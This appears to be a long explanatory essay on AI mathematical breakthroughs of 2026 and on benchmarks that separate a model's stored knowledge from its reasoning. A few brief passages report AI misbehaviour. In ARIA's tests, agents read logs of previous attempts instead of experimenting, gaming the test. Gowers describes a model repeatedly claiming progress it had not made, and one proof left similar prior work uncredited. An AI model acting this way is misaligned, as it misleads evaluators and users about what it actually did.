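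The tools used in the proof already existed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University, one of the experts who examined the proof, said that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited. She also thought that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one. Most people had believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. Applying these tools to this problem was new, and it proved fruitful. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

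Persistence also mattered. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly considered a similar approach, but dropped it because such attempts take a long time and often fail. The model wrote hundreds of pages of reasoning and calculation. Even with the largest token budget, it solved the problem only about half the time, Understanding AI reports, but if separate runs are independent, five would produce at least one solution about 97% of the time. The model therefore didn't need thousands of runs, though each run could explore and abandon many ideas.

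Disproving the conjecture depended heavily on knowing where to look. Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove it if given a small hint. The model evidently had enough knowledge and reasoning skill to carry out the proof once it had a direction.

### Gowers's account in August 2026

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a much faster-growing lower bound in Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. It also includes the first example of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite permutations cannot approximate. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* cites OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to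 find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medalist, tried to explain these successes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, published on 12 August (Gowers, 2026). He noted that models' most famous results were nearly all examples or counterexamples, but doubted that models had a special talent for finding them. Models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts before one succeeds. Both advantages help in the search for an example, where a mathematician can often try standard objects one after another, combine them in standard ways, or pick one at random.

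Other methods need a sense of whether an approach is making progress, which Gowers calls a "nose". One such method is to begin proving that an unspecified object has the desired property, and work out along the way what the object must be like. Gowers thought models were weaker at these methods. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, its suggestions often looked promising until he thought about them carefully. Its replies also included claims to have reduced his question to a narrower one, sometimes five times in a row without obvious progress.

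Speed can make up for poor judgement in short proofs but not in long ones. Suppose that each step offers ten possible ideas and that a mathematician can safely dismiss eight of them. For a proof with ten steps, the mathematician has 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, paths to consider, while a solver that dismisses nothing has 10¹⁰. If the solver is a million times faster, it takes only about ten times as long as the mathematician. With 20 steps, the mathematician has about a million paths and the solver has 10²⁰, so the solver takes about 100 million times as long.

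Gowers gave two reasons why models might be slow to develop this judgement. Published proofs leave out the dead ends that their authors explored, so a model has few examples of good and bad directions to learn from. A fast solver with wide knowledge also has less need to choose carefully. The second reason would weaken if developers penalised dead ends during training, as he suggested they might.

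This account is hard to test, because an idea that looks like deep thought may come from a paper the model has read. Gowers proposed giving carefully chosen problems to weaker models that had seen less of the literature. He also said that a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that a model had cleared the hurdle.

A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, in an n-dimensional grid where each coordinate takes one of three values. The grid has 3ⁿ points. In the card game Set, which is a four-dimensional version, players look for such lines among 81 cards. Before 2016, the best upper limit on the size of a cap set was smaller than 3ⁿ only by a factor slightly larger than n. A short new argument using polynomials reduced the limit to about 2.756ⁿ. Gowers recalled that the method was completely unlike anything he had thought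 of trying, and that others quickly put it to use. He wanted to see methods that are new and surprising, seem natural in hindsight, and would be hard to find by accident.

He expected models to improve quickly, and warned that his post might soon be interesting only as a record of early August 2026.

### OpenAI's October release

Gowers had also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced a flood of results because they work so fast. Eight weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers by another unreleased model on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

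*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release and found that the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the pattern Gowers had set out to explain no longer described most of what models were proving. His explanation could still be right, since wide knowledge and many attempts also help with proofs.

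A typical result took only a modest search. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. Leech and colleagues estimate this at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, which is enough to try and abandon many ideas but not to run the swarms of 10,000 agents used in some earlier work.

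The model also tried 4,000 problems, making progress on about 9% and fully solving about 6%. The release is large partly because the model could try so many problems, which a mathematician focused on one problem can't do. Trying more problems doesn't make the individual proofs any easier. Leech and colleagues count 90 proofs that address problems on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models.

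The most celebrated result concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. All the zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part of the input is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that they all lie on the strip's center line, where the real part is ½. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge, which narrows farther up or down the strip. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

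This "quasi-Riemann" result shows that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most about x^(7/8), compared with about x^(1/2) if the full hypothesis holds. For x = 10²⁴, those limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹². The proof is 199 pages long, and OpenAI did not obtain it by its standard procedure, so finding it probably took far more than three hours. The proof includes a new sieve (a technique for filtering numbers), but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

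The result astonished mathematicians. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with a mathematician's remark that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal. But Gowers's test is about surprising methods, and a surprising theorem can have a proof that uses familiar methods.

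Another proof in the release offers better evidence of judgement. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has whole-number solutions. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula and relies instead on two other new results from the same release. One would expect a solver with some sense of which approaches are promising to abandon a blocked one and prove new results to support another. But the model could also have reached this proof after many failed attempts, and a finished proof doesn't show which happened.

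Roman Sauer, whose work contributed to two of the model's solutions, described the release as both recombination and creativity. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he described a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another that comes from the study of long-term averages. Both solutions use the trick and two papers based on it, although the problems "could not be farther apart", and Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. Another contributor, Henry Wilton, expected that checking and digesting all the proofs would take months.

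### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independent programs had checked every step by the next day.

Much of the groundwork was recent. An internal version of Claude had already shown that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the middle line, a result Lamzouri discusses in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline starts with one of OpenAI's announcements of 6 October and ends on 16 November.

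The proof adapts Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov used the fact that a polynomial can have the same root many times, which can be detected by differentiating it. Whole numbers have nothing quite like this. Alpöge had been working on a toy problem with two ideas, one of them new, and looked for a setting where they would apply to the real problem. The search led to theta lifts, an established way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

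A chain of theta lifts could imitate repeated roots. Claude proposed making the chain about √X steps long for a sum up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for a sum up to a million. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) shows how the proof combines these chains with other established tools from the theory of symmetries among the solutions of equations.

The chain may be the best candidate yet for Gowers's test. Alpöge wrote that the proposed length would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, then added, "And yet, what else could it be?" That is close to Gowers's description of an idea that surprises at first and seems natural in hindsight. But Alpöge is a co-discoverer who works for Claude's developer, and he chose this example. He also says he guided the work to the right setting before Claude far outpaced him. Choosing that setting is a large part of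 what Gowers means by "a nose", so the proof doesn't show that Claude would have found the direction alone.

Other mathematicians can't yet judge the proof's ideas properly. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains insights that will help elsewhere. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still took the main ingredients of the central inequality from the Lean version. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of "Move 37", a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that astonished Go experts and helped it win.

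In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude to Deep Blue. He writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell, and that Claude's approach resembles brute-force search. The proof's length is weak evidence of such a search, because even a single line of argument can be long when a computer has to check every detail. Supporting the comparison would require knowing how many approaches Claude tried and abandoned. A later version has 76,000 lines, under half a percent of the original length, which suggests that much of the first proof was not essential.

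### Recombination in human mathematics

Critics of these results commonly complain that models only recombine known methods. In May, Davide Castelvecchi wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) that AI systems were "mostly rehashing" techniques from the literature. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) made the narrower claim that models were strong at search and recombination but had not built a substantial new theory. Both articles appeared before the October release.

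But human mathematicians do this too. Sauer recalls the saying that each has only a few tricks and keeps reusing them. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, so he counted such a connection as a major advance. Even the cap-set proof used polynomials and a way of counting dimensions that mathematicians already knew. Gowers was surprised by how the proof used them. Very few human papers would pass his test, so failing it isn't evidence that a solver can't reason.

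Combining known methods in a new way takes reasoning skill, but broad knowledge lets a model achieve more with the same skill. A model that reasons only as well as a good mathematician, but knows every field, will find connections that no individual could. Comparing it with one expert therefore exaggerates its reasoning skill. It is fairer to compare it with a group of experts who together know the relevant fields and have been told where to look. Wood thought such a group could have matched the unit distance result.

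That explanation works less well for November. Alpöge had prepared for the Riemann hypothesis since his student days by learning every tool he thought he might need. He therefore had much of the relevant knowledge, and the gap between him and Claude was much smaller than it would be for a geometer who had never studied algebraic number theory. Claude still outpaced him near the end, which its speed may partly explain.

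### Research tasks without a proof checker

Success in mathematics may not carry over to research where nobody can check an answer automatically. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

No tool like Lean can reject a bad argument in a report on industry trends, for example. A model with the weak nose that Gowers described might stop at its first attempt at such a report, or fail to pick out the key findings.

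Poor judgement would also limit how much the model could gain from making many attempts. Suppose each attempt at a report has a 20% chance of being good. With ten independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise a good one, the model has an 89% chance of ending up with a good report. If it can't tell good attempts from bad ones, its chance stays at 20% however many it makes.

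## Tests that change what the model knows and keep the problem the same

A proof or a test score depends on the model's knowledge, its reasoning skill and the amount of search. Researchers can separate the effect of knowledge from the rest by keeping a problem's structure fixed, changing how much the model's stored knowledge helps, and comparing the scores.

The formula P(correct) = p^m × r^k shows why this works. Models A and B tied at 58% on questions with two facts and two steps because B's better reasoning made up for its narrower knowledge. If a researcher prints the two facts above each question, the required inferences stay the same, but the chance of having each fact (p) rises to 1 for both models, leaving only the reasoning term. A then scores 0.80², or 64%, and B scores 0.95², or 90%.

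Researchers can change how much relevant knowledge a model has by renaming everything in a problem, altering its rules, supplying the facts, or training a model on text that omits those facts. All of these methods tend to change something besides knowledge, and the effect is easy to mistake for a difference in reasoning.

### Renaming the world

In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two sets of encyclopedia-style pages that are almost identical, except that one uses real names, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and the other uses invented ones, such as Caleb Ardent. A model can use what it has read about Hinton to answer a question about him, but not to answer the same question about Ardent.

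The researchers began with a connected set of facts from Wikidata, such as where a person studied and which city that university is in. A language model then gave every named person, place and organisation a new name of the same kind. Related names still matched, so when Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They also moved all dates by 39 years to hide the real dates while keeping parents older than their children.

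Next, a model wrote a page about each person or thing using the invented names, so that it had no outside facts to add. A model writing about Austria, for example, might add something it knows about Vienna. The researchers then put the real names back to make a second set of pages with the same sentences. Finally, they told a model that the names were false, asked it to guess the real subject of each invented page, and threw out every page whose subject it guessed correctly.

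This left more than 6,000 pages in each world and 1,200 matching pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question is who gave their name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. To answer it, a model has to identify the city (Vancouver) and then its namesake (George Vancouver). The second question is the same but about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis.

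The knowledge advantage gap is the model's score in the real world minus its score in the invented one:

KA = P(real) − P(invented).

The table shows results for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct answer.

| What the model could use | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its memory only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
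| One search of the pages | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Several searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Ten pages, including all the right ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

Without any pages, the model scored 21.6 in the real world and 0.2 in the invented one, a gap of 21.4 points, so nearly all of its real-world score came from stored facts. When given the right pages, it did slightly better in the invented world. It could evidently follow a chain of unfamiliar names just as well as one of familiar names.

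The gaps in the two middle rows must therefore come mostly from finding the pages. A single search found 56% of the pages needed in the real world and 45% in the invented one. The search tool used a language model to index the pages, so part of the gap comes from the tool handling unfamiliar names less well, not from GPT-5-mini's reasoning.

Gu and colleagues point out that a single search widened the gap between real-world and invented-world scores from 21.4 to 25.4 points, and suggest that it reinforces models' reliance on stored knowledge. But the invented-world score also rose from 1% of the real-world score with no search to 49% with one search and 70% with several. If knowledge and reasoning multiply, as they do in the formula, this ratio is a better measure than the difference, because the reasoning term cancels. By that measure, stored facts mattered less with each improvement in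 search.

The same method gives a rough estimate of recall. Dividing GPT-5-mini's real-world score from memory (21.6) by its score with the right pages (88.1) gives about 0.25. If we treat the scores as probabilities, the model could recall everything it needed for about a quarter of the questions. The questions needed two to four facts, and for a question that needed three, this works out to about 63% per fact.

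The gap can also be well below zero. Given the right pages, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 66.4 in the real world and 76.7 in the invented one, apparently because its stored facts interfered with what it was reading. A gap near zero could therefore mean that stored facts help and hurt by about equal amounts.

Stored facts helped much more in another task, where GPT-5-mini had to find its own way from one page to another by clicking links, within 30 steps. When it saw only the links, it succeeded 51% of the time in the real world and 20% in the invented one. When it could also read the pages, it succeeded 52% and 31% of the time. In the real world, the model often used geography to navigate, guessing for instance that a page about Ghent would link to pages about Brussels. When it saw only the links, 48% of its steps mentioned something that wasn't on any page it had visited.

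Models' scores when they are given the right pages suggest that invented names don't make text much harder for them to read, at least for short chains of two to four facts. The names could still cause difficulty in a long document with hundreds of them, because a model has to assemble each one from more pieces and has no associations to help keep them apart.

A bigger limitation is that renaming hides only facts about named things. The model can still use general facts, such as that medical schools train doctors, and every method it has learned. The knowledge advantage gap therefore measures only one part of knowledge breadth. It also depends on the model not recognising the renamed pages. The final check relied on GPT-5-mini's guesses, and a model with much broader knowledge might recognise pages that GPT-5-mini could not. Building both worlds cost only $372 in model fees, so researchers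 can afford to repeat the check and make new worlds as models improve.

### Altering familiar problems

An older approach uses real-world tasks but changes their rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues took eleven tasks that models did well and altered an assumption in each. One altered task was to add numbers in base 9, where a digit carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 57 + 26 is 83 in base 10 and 84 in base 9. The procedure is the same, but having memorised ordinary sums doesn't help. GPT-4 and other models of the time could still do some of the altered tasks, but they consistently did worse than on the originals.

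*GSM-Symbolic* (2025), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, did something similar with school arithmetic. It turned problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Scores dropped when only the numbers changed, and dropped much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

An altered problem may be harder in itself, so even at the time these results did not prove that language models could not reason, though many readers thought they did. Someone who grew up with base 10 also makes more mistakes in base 9. A failure may also come from a strong habit, as it did for the chess experts who overlooked a better but less familiar solution. Wu and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking simple extra questions to check that the model had understood the new rule.

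The models in both studies are now outdated. A model that can work for three hours and prove a new theorem, as OpenAI's did in October 2026, is unlikely to fail a school problem because its numbers were changed, but current models still make mistakes on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, has 544 elementary questions about text and images, such as counting the blocks on a table. They come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports a top score of 92.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), the best of the 18 models solved almost every family at least once, but none answered every repeat and variation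 correctly.

This exam measures reliability, and errors on it aren't evidence of memorisation. A model that gets each question right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four in a family right only 92% of the time (0.98⁴). To detect memorisation, researchers need an original question that models have probably seen and variations they haven't, but all four versions in this exam appeared at the same time.

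Altered problems can also become less useful as a test once they are public, because they can end up in a model's training data. Information can also leak while a test is running. ARIA (2026), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts AI agents in simulated worlds whose rules they have to discover by experiment. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes looked through previous attempts instead of experimenting.

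### Supplying the facts

When students fail an exam, their teacher can check whether they had forgotten the material by letting them retake it with the book. Researchers can test a language model the same way, by comparing its score from memory (closed-book) with its score when the facts are in its input (open-book). The difference estimates how much missing knowledge lowered the closed-book score, and the errors that remain in the open-book test should come from reasoning.

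In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each of 1,500 problems into the facts it needed and asked the model about each fact ten times. They counted a fact as missing if the right answer wasn't the most common one. They then gave the model the whole problem, once without help and once with its missing facts attached. In one set of 500 problems, the model had to link facts from Wikidata, for instance to find where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. In another, it had to write a program using specified functions, and the facts explained how those functions work.

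The table shows how often the final answer was right. The margins of error are about four points.

| Model | Linked facts, closed book | Linked facts, open book | Programs, closed book | Programs, open book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 17% | 91% | 24% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 33% | 34% | 29% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 94% | 48% | 49% |

GPT-4.1-mini's results fit the simple interpretation. On linked facts, missing knowledge lowered its score by about 44 points and everything else lowered it by about 6. On programs, missing facts lowered its score by almost nothing, so its many failures there had another cause. The related model o4-mini, which thinks for longer, correctly used every required fact in 77% of its programming answers, but only 41% of its programming answers both used every fact correctly and worked. So 47% of the answers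 that used every fact still failed (1 − 40.6/77.0). Weak reasoning probably caused many of these failures, although a program can also fail because of a detail missing from the list of facts.

Supplying the facts hardly changed Llama's accuracy on the Wikidata problems, and the share of its answers that drew on all the required facts stayed at 13%. Llama mostly ignored the facts it was given, so its 34% accuracy does not measure how well it reasons from known facts, or show that it reasons far worse than a Qwen model with less than a sixth of its parameters. Some of its correct answers were probably luck, since a model that names the wrong president can still give the right birthplace for the president's spouse. An open-book score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also check that the model used the supplied facts.

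Supplying facts can also give away part of the solution. If a model receives exactly the facts it lacks, it no longer has to work out which ones matter, and that was the difficult part of Swanson's discovery about fish oil. Feng and colleagues tested this by attaching the missing facts for all 500 problems at once. The share of Qwen's answers that were correct and used every required fact fell from 84% to 22%, while GPT-4.1-mini's share stayed at 71%.

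In a third set, of math problems, the "facts" were steps of the solution, such as the length of the third side of a right triangle. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 94% to 99% when it received the steps it had got wrong. That gain is weak evidence about the effect of knowledge, because the researchers had done some of the model's reasoning.

### Training a model on old text

Researchers can also keep a model from learning certain facts by training it on text that doesn't contain them. Developers do this when they remove hazardous material from training data. Training only on old books and newspapers excludes much more, since nothing printed in 1930 mentions digital computers or DNA's double helix.

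Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation, so any difference between the two models has to come from the text.

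The modern twin did better on average across standard benchmarks. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut the difference roughly in half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers. This suggests that a model can learn these general skills about equally well from either body of text, and that much of the modern twin's lead comes from knowledge of the last hundred years.

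The other half of the difference is harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans explain some of it. The software that converted the printed pages to text made so many mistakes that models trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The old books also cover a different mix of subjects.

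Another part may be the language of the tests. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913. They took a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and kept only timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. They then had a modern model rewrite many of these scenes in old-fashioned English, so that someone baking cookies might bake biscuits at the hearth instead. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40% and talkie's hardly changed (51% and 52%). Qwen's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2, although the rewritten scenes were supposed to be as difficult as the originals. Unfamiliar wording could also lower any model's score on a test that uses invented names or strange rules.

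The researchers used programming to test whether talkie could learn something completely new. They showed old-text models and modern ones a few Python programs, asked for new ones, and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse, solving only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but a model that makes small edits to its examples and gets 100 tries will sometimes hit the right one by chance. Old-text models also improved slowly but steadily with size, which is better evidence.

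Talkie's poor result doesn't show that it reasons badly, though. Text from before 1931 lacks both facts about Python and the millions of worked programs from which a modern model learns methods for breaking a task into instructions. Those methods are knowledge too, so training only on old text removes much more knowledge than using invented names does. But it may also give a model less practice in the step-by-step inference that programs contain, and the test can't separate that effect from the loss of knowledge.

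Talkie also knows far less about its own period than a current model does, so the century of later knowledge it lacks is not the only difference between them. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 23 points and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.

Keeping later facts out was difficult. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list some of the laws he signed, and give some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can get in through a book with the wrong date in a library catalogue, or through a modern introduction to an old book. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, including one about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that a library had filed under the year the series began.

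The leaks are small by one measure. When Luo and colleagues asked talkie about 1,025 events after 1930, it showed some real knowledge of 0.9% of them, compared with 53% of 719 earlier events. Leaks this small are acceptable in a study of average scores, but they are a much more serious problem for a test that depends on a single discovery, because one leaked page could contain the answer.

Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used one version of Claude to judge talkie's replies and another to chat with it, and they acknowledge that this made talkie somewhat modern. TypewriterLM's developers were stricter and allowed training replies to contain only words from the old source text, plus common words such as "the".

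### The relativity test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of general AI in which a model is trained only on what people knew in 1911, to see whether it can find general relativity. Einstein completed this theory, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915. A model that passed could not have recalled the theory, provided no later knowledge had leaked into its training data. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Hassabis proposed the test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose using known scientific breakthroughs in the same way.

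Tom Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, had argued a month earlier in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) that language models would fail. The paper goes through the ways a thinker can reach a conclusion, including induction, which finds a general rule in many observations. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because the observations fitted Newton's theory almost perfectly. The one known exception was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce.

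Deduction derives consequences from assumptions, but Einstein needed new assumptions. That leaves abduction, coming up with an explanation for something puzzling. As The Decoder explains, Zahavy accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis, but he thinks they can't invent one for which no words exist yet. Einstein did this by imagining what a person would feel when falling or accelerating, and Zahavy thinks a model would need something similar, such as a realistic internal simulation of the physical world.

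But he concedes that a current model could plausibly derive the theory if it started from Einstein's assumptions of 1915, and could notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with a constant speed of light. He thinks it might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann found nearly the right equations, but the two men dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity. So he and Hassabis disagree about one step, the choice of assumptions.

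Zahavy makes a good case that neither data nor logic alone could have supplied this step, but not that a language model is structurally unable to take it. A model could propose many sets of assumptions, work out what follows from each, and keep those that avoid the contradictions and still agree with Newton where Newton is right. This would replace some of Einstein's insight with a larger search. The search might be hopelessly slow, for the reason Gowers gave about long proofs, but that depends on how much computation it needs and how well the model judges which assumptions to try, and nobody has measured either for a problem like this. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle whether a model could take such a step, because a mathematician who proves a conjecture has a fixed question and usually fixed axioms.

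An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gives Zahavy some support. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, it learned something from the data but came up with a different, wrong law for each system. That is a warning about models that learn only to predict orbits. Unlike this model, a general language model may be able to write out equations and check them.

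A 1911 cutoff is too late to test the whole of Zahavy's jump. Einstein had the idea that acceleration imitates gravity in 1907 and published it before the cutoff. A model trained on the German physics journals could start from that idea, and the mathematics of curved spaces was also in print. The model would still have to connect the two, as Einstein did in 1912, but testing the whole jump requires a cutoff of about 1906.

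Attempts so far have mostly failed. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it some experimental results that physicists could already observe. One of its responses about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, described light as breaking up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which supplies much of the step that Zahavy considers hardest, and it still made no progress.

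These failures provide little evidence for or against Zahavy's argument, because the models are too weak for the easier steps as well. Talkie, the largest of them when it came out, correctly answered 36% of the harder questions on a school science test, where guessing gives about 25%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far weaker than current ones, and a 1911 cutoff leaves less text than a 1930 one. For now, nobody can build a model that reasons as well as those of 2026 but knows only what was known in 1911.

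In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking modern models to solve puzzles that describe landmark results without any of the field's own terms. This takes much less compute than training on old text, but the answer is probably still in the model's memory. Most physicists would recognise the equivalence principle in a puzzle about a person in a closed box who can't tell falling from floating, and a model trained on physics textbooks probably would too. Researchers could apply the check from SynthWorlds by telling the model that the puzzle hides a famous discovery, asking it to name the discovery, and dropping every puzzle it recognises.

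## Tests designed to need little prior knowledge

Some researchers write new problems that require almost no facts, instead of disguising famous discoveries. In the formula P(correct) = p^m × r^k, they try to bring m, the number of facts needed, close to zero, so that the score depends almost entirely on reasoning.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

The best-known tests of this kind go back to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. Chollet thought that skill at a task was a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with training data or program the solution in. A chess program may beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skill, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it has had. In simplified form, a system's intelligence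 is the average, over many tasks, of

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is the share of the information needed for a task that the system has at the start, and experience is the share it picks up from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond what the practice examples require. Suppose two systems become equally good at a new game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.1, but one needs 0.1 of experience and the other needs 0.7. Dividing generalisation difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience gives scores of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the first system is four times as intelligent by this measure.

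Chollet defined these shares using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and nobody can calculate that length in general. A practical test can only hold the shares roughly constant, by giving every solver the same few examples of a new task and assuming only knowledge that everyone has. The formula also measures information but not computation, so a system that tries a billion rules before answering gets the same score as one that finds the rule at once. The measure therefore doesn't separate reasoning skill from the amount of search.

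### An ARC puzzle

With the paper, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts at producing the second. The rules use only ideas that children typically have before the age of four, such as objects, inside and outside, and small numbers.

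*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two grids of five by five cells. In the first, a green shape lies in the upper left, and a square of four cells, one yellow and three blue, lies in the lower right. In the second, the green shape has turned by an amount that depends on the position of the yellow cell. The solver has to work out this rule from the examples and then turn a new, L-shaped piece by the right amount. A random guess is almost certain to be wrong, because 25 cells with ten possible colours allow 10²⁵ answers.

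### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. The program that won a 2020 contest solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, reports that models without a chain of thought still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and training data. This is good evidence that the puzzles need more than broad knowledge. Scores rose quickly only when models began to reason at length in late 2024, when o3 reached 87.5%.

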